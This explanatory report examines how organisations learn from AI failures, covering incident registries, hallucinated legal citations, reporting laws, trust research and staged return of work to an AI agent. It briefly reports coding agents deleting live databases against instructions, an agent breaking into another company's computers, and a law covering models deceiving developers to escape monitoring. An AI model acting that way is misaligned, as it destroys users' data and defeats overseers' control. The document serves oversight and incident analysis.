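| Someone observed an attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
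| The system failed without any attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Someone reported a weakness to the vendor or public | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers demonstrated an attack | 86 | 3 |

The share of harmful events, 24%, depends mainly on how many records come from each row. If researchers published 100 more harmless demonstrations next month, the share would fall to 19% without any agent becoming safer. Leaving out the ten websites that supplied the most records raises it to 40%. Nobody can calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents carried out, including those that went well.

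The registry is more useful to people who design tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents. In every one of those tests, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. An agent could pass them all and still delete a database on its own initiative, as the 92 failures without an attacker suggest. (Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, which may have influenced what they collected.)

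Even this registry has large gaps. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not show whether any safeguard worked or failed, which is often what another deployer would most like to know. In one record, a coding agent on Replit, a programming platform, reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions to change nothing. Nine months later, a different company's coding agent deleted the PocketOS database. The two cases may have had different causes, but the first gave every hosting company a reason to check whether an agent could delete its customers' data in one step.

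### The same false citations in thousands of cases

Lawyers keep submitting false citations, and poor technical detail can't explain why. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented. The case, *Mata v. Avianca*, became famous, and its lesson is simple: lawyers should look up every case before citing it. Simon Willison, a software developer who wrote about the case at the time, expected the publicity to "inoculate" other lawyers, but in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) he calls that assumption naive.

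Damien Charlotin, a French legal scholar, keeps a database of such cases called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, so it omits false citations that nobody noticed. The counts for June and December 2025 come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and the latest count comes from Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

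| Date | Cases in the database | Average added per week since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | – |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 20 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 35 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 32 |

Some judges issued standing orders about AI, and professional bodies published opinions and ran courses, but AI-tainted filings continued, according to Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*. Penalties have also risen. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a Florida case that ended with more than $85,000 in legal fees and a referral for discipline. Florida has since changed its court rules to require filings to include a verification that the cited authorities exist and are cited accurately, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Courts have even criticised lawyers for failing to spot false citations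 in their opponents' filings, according to an ABA Journal article quoted by Currier (2026).

Law firms have written policies and trained their staff. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a firm that had an AI policy and more than 200 trained employees. The lawyer who chaired its AI subcommittee filed a document containing quotations that did not exist. When he learned of the error, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate description of the cases. The correction was a very narrow form of single-loop learning. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and did not penalise the firm.

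Some people who make this mistake are also hard to reach with any warning. In Britain, people representing themselves were responsible for most of this year's cases, according to a Guardian report quoted in guestposter's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). They don't attend professional courses, and many will bring only one case. But the same report concerned a senior prosecutor who had cited an invented case in the High Court. The Guardian understood that the invented case came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. Someone who has learned not to trust chatbots may not realise that the lesson also applies to search engines.

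Answers from specialised legal research tools still need checking. These tools look up documents before answering, but UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study in which leading tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time.

### Whether growing use explains the rise

More people use AI to write court documents than in 2023, so the count could rise even if each user became more careful. The number of known cases depends roughly on three things:

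known cases = documents written with AI × chance that one contains an uncaught false citation × chance that a court notices and the case reaches the database

If people file four times as many documents written with AI, and each is half as likely to contain a false citation, the number of documents with false citations doubles. Nobody knows how many court documents people write with AI, so nobody can calculate the error rate. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares the roughly 955 American cases of false citations known at the time with the about 40 million lawsuits filed in the US since January 2023, which gives one in roughly 41,000. Clio sells software to law firms, and the 40 million includes many lawsuits in which nobody used AI. But Charlotin also told Robert that he doesn't think there are very many cases, all things considered.

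The last part of the formula has changed too. Charlotin began his database only in April 2025, and some of its early growth came from adding older cases. eDiscovery Today doubted this, asking why better searching had not turned up many cases from earlier years. Later figures suggest that it did turn up some. Robert counts 462, 435 and 376 cases in the first three quarters of 2026, and 117 so far in the fourth. If he counted cases by their own dates and covered the whole database, 944 of the 2,334 cases date from before 2026. The database contained only 690 in mid-December 2025, so Charlotin must have found most of the other 254 late.

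The recent fall is also less certain because the 117 cases cover only part of a quarter, and more cases from the summer may still turn up. If the fall is real, it can't easily be explained by people using AI less. Charlotin attributes it mainly to better models and tools. If that is right, it supports the view that automated errors can be easier to correct, since a few developers would have reduced the errors after three years of warnings to lawyers had failed to.

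Some evidence suggests that improvement has not been steady. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* tested eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT on about 100 legal drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations. Early versions of GPT-4o did much better than GPT-3.5, but the later GPT-5.1 did worse than those early versions and hallucinated 6.57% of its citations. If such errors were independent, a document with 20 citations would have a 74% chance of containing at least one. Newer models have replaced GPT-5.1, so Charlotin could still be right about 2026. But a developer's correction can evidently be lost in a later version.

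The errors may also be getting harder to spot. In February 2026 a US appeals court said that the problem is now often false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). A lawyer who only checks that each case exists will miss these, and so may a judge. Charlotin's database covers false quotations only when a court finds them. Some of the apparent fall could therefore be due to a change in the kind of error.

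Growing use and better searching probably each explain part of the rise up to early 2026. Neither explains why individual lawyers still fail to look up cases after years of publicity. Science has a similar problem, but it is less likely to be detected because authors have no opponent with a reason to check their references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 were hallucinated. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them.

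People in both professions know the lesson, but applying it depends on each person remembering to check. Aviation has often built its lessons into equipment and compulsory procedures. A court could do something similar by having its filing system look up every citation and return documents that cite cases it can't find. Charlotin has already built a program that checks references. Catching false quotations would still require comparing them with the text of each decision, and the court would have to avoid rejecting documents that cite real cases missing from its database.

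### What the law requires companies to report

Voluntary reporting has produced little technical detail about AI failures, so governments have begun to require reports. The table sets out three such duties.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | US crash reporting order for automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Makers and operators of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance |
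| What | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights | Critical safety incidents, such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | Crashes, including those in which someone dies or goes to hospital |
| How soon | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 5 days for serious crashes; monthly for some lesser ones |
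| Who may read the reports | The authorities, under confidentiality rules | State officials; the public gets an anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Anyone, except for details the company has asked to keep confidential |

The EU's reporting duty has hardly begun to operate. It was due to start in August 2026, but amendments agreed this year postpone the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 for uses such as deciding on benefits, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The reporting article is in a different chapter of the Act from those rules, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it will have little to apply to before those dates. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

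If the benefits office were in the EU and used a trained model, its system would normally be high-risk under the AI Act. The office would have to report any serious incident to the provider, and then to the authorities. But a wrongful refusal would count as a serious incident only if it caused serious harm or breached a law protecting fundamental rights. The Act would not cover a fixed-rule program that wrongly refused 200 people, because it does not treat such a program as AI.

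California's law has been in force since January 2026. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, although it also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone, as OpenAI's did in July, would not necessarily qualify. Officials may learn a good deal from the reports they receive, but other developers will see only an anonymised and aggregated summary, which may not be detailed enough to help them find the same fault in their own models.

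The crash reporting order, which NHTSA first issued in 2021 and last loosened in June 2025, comes closest to aviation's openness. NHTSA publishes the data, but companies can ask it to withhold the description of the crash and the software version, the details another company would need most. The order covers only crashes, so companies do not have to report a driverless taxi that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. NHTSA can use its other powers to investigate such near misses, as it did with Waymo.

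None of the three duties protects an individual engineer the way NASA's system protects a pilot. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) propose a voluntary, anonymised database modelled on NASA's and run by the US standards agency NIST, along with compulsory disclosure of severe incidents. They also want insurers to pool their records of AI failures and to encourage or require a technical report before settling a major claim. Insurers can't issue subpoenas, but a company with a large loss has good reason to cooperate with an insurer that can withhold payment. They point to American medicine, where pooled malpractice claims led to better practices and helped to reduce deaths sharply. Several of them work for insurers, including one that specialises in AI, so they would benefit from the market they want to build.

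An AI version of NASA's reporting system would need a different kind of protection for the people who report. The FAA can reassure pilots because it controls the penalty they fear most. NIST does not license engineers, and it can't promise that their employers won't dismiss them or that a state won't use their reports in a lawsuit. California's law protects some employees who report serious dangers, but it may not protect an engineer who reports a minor near miss. Legislators would have to decide whether such reports can be used in court, as they did for the NTSB's accident reports.

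## Deciding how far to trust a person or system after an error

After correcting an error, the benefits office has to decide how much work to leave to the person or system that made it. The clerk who wrongly refused the claim in May could go back to deciding claims alone, or a supervisor could read her refusals for a while. The office has the same choice with a program or an AI agent. If it trusts the clerk or system too little, it may hand the work to someone who makes more mistakes, but if it trusts them too much and the correction didn't work, the error will harm more claimants.

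### Trust and calibrated trust

Trust is a willingness to rely on someone or something. It is calibrated when it matches how often the person or system is right on the task in question. Reliance can continue without trust. An office's staff may distrust a program but keep using it because the contract has three years left, or because the clerks who used to do the work have gone.

Suppose the office has checked 2,000 decisions by an AI agent and found 40 errors, a rate of 2%. If the agent decides another 50 claims, the chance of at least one error is:

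1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

An error is therefore more likely than not, and one error barely changes the office's estimate of the error rate. The agent has now made 41 errors in 2,050 decisions, which is still 2%. The office should correct the decision and look for the cause, but it would be a mistake to give all the work back to clerks who get 4% of claims wrong. Four or more errors in 50 decisions would be a better reason to worry, because an agent with a 2% error rate would make that many in less than 2% of batches of 50.

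The office should react much more strongly if an error returns after somebody claims to have fixed it. Suppose four in five of the developer's past corrections worked, so the office starts out 80% confident in the new one. If the correction failed, the fault still affects 2% of claims and has a 64% chance of appearing in the next 50. If the correction worked, this kind of error should be very rare, perhaps one claim in 10,000, and the chance of seeing it in 50 claims is about 0.5%. When the error does return, the office can compare the two explanations:

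correction failed: 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.128

correction worked: 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.004

The first is 32 times as likely as the second, so the office's confidence in the correction should fall from 80% to about 3%. Fifty claims without a repeat would have raised it only to about 92%, which is a good reason to restore work slowly and withdraw it quickly.

An overall error rate can also hide large differences between kinds of claim. A fixed-rule program that refuses someone because she had two paydays in May will refuse everyone in the same position, so it may be wrong on only 2% of all claims but on every claim of that kind. The office should stop using the program for those claims and keep using it for the rest. A clerk who makes the same mistake may not know the rule, or may just have slipped, and her supervisor has to find out which. One error by a program can therefore justify a firmer conclusion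 than one error by a person.

A good record on one task does not justify trust on another. Reviewers who have checked two thousand of an agent's decisions about claims still have no evidence about whether it might delete the claims database.

### How people react when an algorithm errs

People tend to rely less on an algorithm than on a person after seeing both err, even when the algorithm is more accurate. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named this tendency. In the first of its five studies, 361 participants played admissions officers and used details from old applications to forecast how well business students had done. A statistical model made forecasts from the same details. Before the forecasts that counted, some participants saw the results of 15 forecasts by the model, by themselves or by both, and the rest saw none. All participants then chose whether the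 model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it. In the first study, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 using the model's forecasts, compared with $1.38 using their own.

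Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. The table compares people who had seen no results with people who had seen only that forecaster's results. It leaves out one study in which everyone saw both forecasters' results.

| Task, and the person competing with the model | Confidence in the model, before and after seeing results | Confidence in the person, before and after seeing results |
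|---|---|---|
| Students' success, participant's own forecasts | 3.04, 2.49 | 2.70, 2.47 |
| Air passengers from each US state, participant's own forecasts | 3.40, 3.34 | 2.85, 2.90 |
| The same task with a larger sample | 3.75, 3.34 | 2.92, 2.78 |
| Students' success, another participant's forecasts | 3.30, 2.86 | 3.11, 2.79 |

The last row is closest to a manager's position, since managers mostly judge other people's mistakes. In that study, confidence in the person also fell, by 0.32 points compared with 0.44 for the model. Some of the difference between the person and the model in the other studies may therefore come from people being lenient with themselves.

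Some loss of confidence in the model was also reasonable, because participants had expected far too much of it. In the larger study of air passengers, people who had seen no results thought the model would give 30 of the 50 states exactly the right rank. It got six right, while participants got about two. Participants' more serious mistake was to have about equal confidence in the model and the person after seeing the model's results, even though the model was clearly better. Most then chose the person.

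People do not necessarily distrust algorithms from the start. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, ran six experiments in which members of the public followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. Staff who react this way but lose trust after seeing an algorithm make a mistake could rely too heavily on a new system until its first visible error, and too little afterwards.

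### Whether improvement restores trust

Dietvorst and colleagues said their research had little to offer on how to regain people's trust. But they noticed that participants thought people learned from mistakes better than the model did, and later researchers tested whether changing this belief would help.

In *Watch Me Improve*, Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020) asked 452 people in the United States to imagine managing a call centre and to forecast how many calls it would receive on a particular day. After eight practice rounds, all participants received advice on a ninth forecast, which affected their pay. The researchers described the adviser as either an industry expert or prediction software. Some participants had never seen the adviser's work, while others had seen its forecasts and the correct answers throughout the practice rounds. In that second group, some saw an adviser whose errors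 stayed between 4.5% and 6.3%, and others saw one whose errors fell from 12% to 4.5%. The expert and the software gave identical forecasts.

Berger and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (revised forecast − first forecast) / (adviser's forecast − first forecast)

If someone first forecasts 5,000 calls, hears that the adviser expects 6,000 and changes the forecast to 5,600, the weight is 0.6, or 60%. The averages were as follows.

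| What participants had seen of the adviser | Industry expert | Prediction software |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Errors that did not shrink | 64.2% | 39.9% |
| Errors that shrank | 54.9% | 63.6% |

People relied much less on the software after seeing it make errors that did not shrink, and significantly more when its errors shrank. They then no longer treated the software significantly differently from the expert. The evidence for algorithm aversion is weaker, because the gap between 64.2% for the expert and 39.9% for the software was only marginally significant.

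These figures also give a rough test of whether people trusted the advice the right amount. In an earlier trial, people's own forecasts were wrong by 5.5% on average, and the researchers made the advisers about as accurate. When two forecasts are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, it is best to average them, which gives the advice a weight of 50%. By that standard, people who had not seen the software err relied on it far too much, and those who had seen errors that did not shrink relied on it slightly too little. Seeing errors may have brought people's trust closer to the right level, even though their lower reliance looks like aversion.

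The recovery in trust is harder to justify. The improving software had the worse record overall, with an average error of 6.3% compared with 5.5% for the other version. By the last practice round, both were wrong by about 4.5%. Participants had little reason to expect the improving software to make a better ninth forecast, yet they gave its advice 24 percentage points more weight.

Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, looked more directly at whether people believe that humans and algorithms can learn from mistakes. In one of their seven studies, 200 people read about either a psychologist or an algorithm with the same record of judging people's personalities correctly 80% of the time. On a scale from 1 to 7, the psychologist's ability to learn from mistakes was rated 5.77 and the algorithm's 4.48. Participants also trusted the psychologist slightly more.

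In another study, 300 people chose whether a psychologist or an algorithm should assess someone's personality, believing that a correct choice could win them a dollar. Among those who knew nothing about the algorithm's record, 26.7% chose it, compared with 50.5% of those who knew that it had been right 80% of the time. The share was 66.3% among those who read that it had been right 60% of the time in its first three months, 70% in its first six and 80% in its first year. If these figures are cumulative and the workload was steady, the algorithm was right about 90% of the time in the second half of the year, which would have given those participants a good reason to prefer it.

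But people can also come to trust a system more without any evidence that it has improved. Reich and colleagues asked 200 people whether they wanted to estimate an artwork's quality themselves or leave it to software. When the researchers called the software an "algorithm", 43.6% chose it, compared with 66.7% when they called it a "machine learning algorithm". Neither group knew how accurate it was. Chacon, Kausel and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in *Preventing algorithm aversion*, which reports five studies with 1,167 people. Participants did financial or health care tasks with money at stake, and used algorithms more when the algorithms had a "learning" label. Use of the labelled algorithms also rose faster once their advice had improved beyond a certain point.

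The term "machine learning" can easily mislead a buyer because it covers two kinds of system. Berger and colleagues distinguish systems that go on learning in use from those that developers train only before release. A system of the second kind will keep its fault until somebody retrains it or changes something around it. Even a system that goes on learning may not learn from the error that worries the office, so the label cannot replace rerunning the claim from May on the version now in use.

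### When one failure counts against other systems

Errors can also reduce trust in systems that had nothing to do with them. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments on this with 3,724 people, mostly about public services. In one, participants read a news story, adapted from a real case, about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, and others that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same work in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations. The average rating was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was about the same size in similar experiments with people who worked or had trained in technology and with a nationally representative sample.

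The main reason seems to be that people think algorithms are much alike. In one experiment, participants rated the similarity of algorithms that do this kind of work at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.46 for people who do it. Knowing more about AI did not reduce the effect, but it disappeared when the researchers told participants that different contractors had trained the states' algorithms and that the algorithms had little in common.

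The effect also disappeared when participants read that the second state's algorithm would only assist a person, who would make the final decision. Participants had less reason to be reassured by this, because they did not know how carefully the person would check the algorithm's output, and a clerk with two minutes for each case may approve almost anything.

In three of the experiments, some people read about an algorithm's failure and others read about a human failure. The first group was less willing to use a public service that relied on another algorithm than the second group was to use one that relied on another person. If benefit claimants react the same way, publicity about a faulty program in one state could discourage people elsewhere from seeking benefits they need.

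Whether it is a mistake to generalise from one system's error to other systems depends on what they have in common. Longoni and colleagues argue that government algorithms are unlikely to resemble one another, because agencies develop their own or hire various contractors. That argument is weaker for today's AI agents, since most widely used agents run on models from just three families. If two offices use the same version of a model with the same instructions, each should treat an error in the other's system as an error in its own.

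| What the second system shares with the one that failed | A reasonable response |
|---|---|
| The same program, or the same model version with the same instructions and tools | Assume that it has the fault until a test suggests otherwise |
| The same model, but different instructions or tools | Run the failed case on it several times before relying on it for similar work |
| The same guidance or training data, but a different model | Check whether the guidance or data contain the fault, then run the failed case |
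| Only the fact that both are AI | Carry on as before, and run the failed case if it is cheap to do so |

The same reasoning applies to people, and organisations may generalise too little from one person's error. The clerk's refusal in May followed guidance that all 50 clerks used, so it was strong evidence that her colleagues would make the same mistake. A supervisor who thinks of clerks as individuals could easily miss this and check only that clerk's work.

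### Why other experiments find more leniency

In some experiments, people are more lenient when an algorithm is at fault. Srinivasan and Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, studied how consumers judge a company after an error. In one experiment, 372 people read that an investment firm had lost its customers' money because of a mistake by a financial manager, a computer program, or a program called Charles. Participants also decided how much of a $5 bonus, if they received one, they would give to a hunger charity through the firm.

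| Source of the error | Average opinion of the firm (higher is better) | Average donation |
|---|---|---|
| Financial manager | 3.63 | $1.57 |
| Program | 4.25 | $2.05 |
| Program called Charles | 3.74 | $1.60 |

People viewed the firm more favourably when an unnamed program had made the mistake. Srinivasan and Abi attribute this to a belief that algorithms are less able than people to form intentions, and so less responsible for harm. Giving the program a human name appears to weaken that belief.

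In another experiment, about offensive posts on Twitter, the leniency disappeared when participants read that a machine learning algorithm had chosen the posts. Labelling a system as "learning" to win trust may therefore attract users before a failure but make them angrier with the company afterwards.

These results do not contradict those of Dietvorst and colleagues, because these participants judged a company and did not decide whether to use the algorithm again. An investor could blame a firm less for a software error than for a human one and still want a person to manage her money.

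Jones-Jang and Park (2023), in *How do people react to AI failure?*, offer an explanation for why people sometimes judge AI more harshly than humans after a failure and sometimes more leniently. In their first study, 541 American adults read about a brain operation after which the patient died, or about losing a lawsuit over their life savings. The surgeon or jury was either human or an AI robot. People judged AI more harshly when they felt it had failed to perform consistently, but more leniently when they thought it had little control over the outcome. Overall, they rated the AI's decisions as less fair than the humans' (2.28 versus 2.72 out of 5). An AI surgeon is an extreme example, and reactions to a benefits program could well be milder.

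What people are used to also seems to matter. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, ran two studies with 1,199 people. In the first, participants read about a college that tested either its admissions officer or an algorithm on picking out 30 former students who had failed to graduate. Either way, 16 were missed. The researchers also varied which of the two they presented as the conventional choice, saying it had done the work for ten years, was standard at 85% of colleges, and was essential to the admissions system. Participants rated the seriousness of the error and their concern about it from 1 to 6.

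| Conventional choice | Officer made the error | Algorithm made the error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | 4.23 | 5.01 | 0.78 |
| Algorithm | 4.60 | 4.91 | 0.31 |

When the algorithm was the conventional choice, participants still judged it more harshly than the officer, but the difference shrank by more than half. This was mostly because they judged the officer more harshly, while their judgements of the algorithm hardly changed. Convention had a stronger effect on their recommendations about whom to use in future. When algorithms were the convention, participants were biased against a person who had erred.

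As AI becomes common in more workplaces, the aversion that researchers measured in 2015 may therefore fade, and staff may find it harder to win back work after a mistake. Neither reaction would be calibrated, because how widely a method is used is weak evidence of how often it is right on a particular office's claims.

### What the experiments leave out

Most of these experiments measure reactions to a single failure or a short record of performance. A 2025 robot study of repeated failure found that willingness to give the robot a task again fell from 90% after one failure to 63% after two. It makes sense for trust to fall further after a second failure, especially if someone has tried to repair the robot in between. But these percentages alone can't show whether people trusted the robot too much or too little, which depends on how likely it was to succeed next time.

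Most participants were individuals who did an invented task or read an invented story, often online and for small payments. *Reducing algorithm aversion through experience* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2021) studied algorithm aversion over 40 rounds of share price forecasts. That is long for this kind of research, but an organisation may use a system for years.

Unlike these participants, organisations can keep error records, ask a developer what it changed, test the result, and set rules that bind staff however they feel about the system. They also face different pressures. The manager who bought a system may defend it after an error, and an office with too few clerks may have to keep using it.

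None of these experiments followed organisations as they returned work to a person or system after a correction. It remains unknown whether returning work gradually leads to fewer repeat errors than returning it all at once. The case for doing it gradually therefore rests on how many cases it takes to detect a rare error and on the harm a failed correction can do.

### Returning work in stages

The office can rely less on how people feel about the latest error by agreeing a rule in advance. Under a sensible rule, it would return one kind of work to the agent at a time, give the agent more freedom only when the evidence supports it, and take that freedom away as soon as an error with the same cause recurs. For an AI agent that wrongly refused the claim in May, the stages might look like this.

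| Stage | What the agent does | What justifies starting this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Decides old claims, and nobody acts on the results | The office has an account of the cause and a corrected version to test |
| Shadow | Decides new claims alongside clerks, who don't see its answers | The agent is reliably right on the May claim and variations of it, and still right on claims that it handled correctly before |
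| Draft | Drafts decisions, which a clerk checks and sends | On new claims, the agent makes no more errors than the clerks do, both overall and on the kind of claim that went wrong |
| Limited release | Decides a small share of claims itself, but a clerk reads every refusal before it goes out and every approval soon afterwards | The drafts seldom need correcting, and clerks have caught most of the wrong drafts that the office planted to test their checking |
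| Normal use | Decides all claims of this kind, while clerks check a random sample permanently | The error rate has stayed within the agreed limit, and the office has practised stopping the agent and reversing its decisions |

The shadow stage is the fairest comparison between the agent and the clerks, because both decide the same claims without seeing each other's answers. Somebody who knows the rules then has to settle the claims where they differ, and should also check some where they agree, since both may be wrong. If the clerks get 4% of claims wrong, the agent needs about 75 claims in a row without an error to support the conclusion that it does better. Seventy-five ordinary claims may include hardly any from people with an extra payday, so the office should test those claims separately.

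A low correction rate can mean either that the drafts are good or that the clerks have stopped reading them, so the office plants wrong drafts to find out which. If the clerks catch only eight of 20 planted drafts, their approval is weak evidence that the agent is ready to work alone. Before letters go out, the office must remove any planted errors that the clerks missed.

Having the agent write drafts may also make staff more willing to use it again. In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people will use imperfect algorithms if they can modify them even slightly. But clerks' edits can also make drafts worse, so the office should record which edits turned out to be right.

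The rule also has to specify when the agent loses work:

- If an error with the same cause returns, the agent goes back to replay for that kind of claim, because the correction has probably failed.
- If the agent makes a different error, the office corrects it and checks the total. For an agent that normally gets 2% of claims wrong, four errors in 50 would be a reason to go back a stage.
- If the agent does something outside its task or something that nobody can undo, the office withdraws the permission that made this possible, however good the agent's record is.
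- If the developer changes the model, the agent starts again at replay, because the earlier evidence concerns a different version.

It helps to decide beforehand how many errors to accept. Waymo's cars returned to freeways in June 2026 and again drove into closed lanes. If the company had set a limit in June on the number of these incidents per million miles, it might have taken the cars off freeways before California banned them in November.

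The office can return the clerk's duties to her in a similar way, but she may need fewer stages. A supervisor can give her several claims with different pay patterns and ask her to explain each decision. If she understands the new rule, she can go back to deciding claims while the supervisor reads her refusals for a few weeks. Her other work needs no extra checks unless there is a separate reason to doubt it.

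The supervisor should also read other clerks' refusals, since they all followed the same guidance. This is more likely to find the remaining errors, and it gives the clerk less reason to hide her next mistake.
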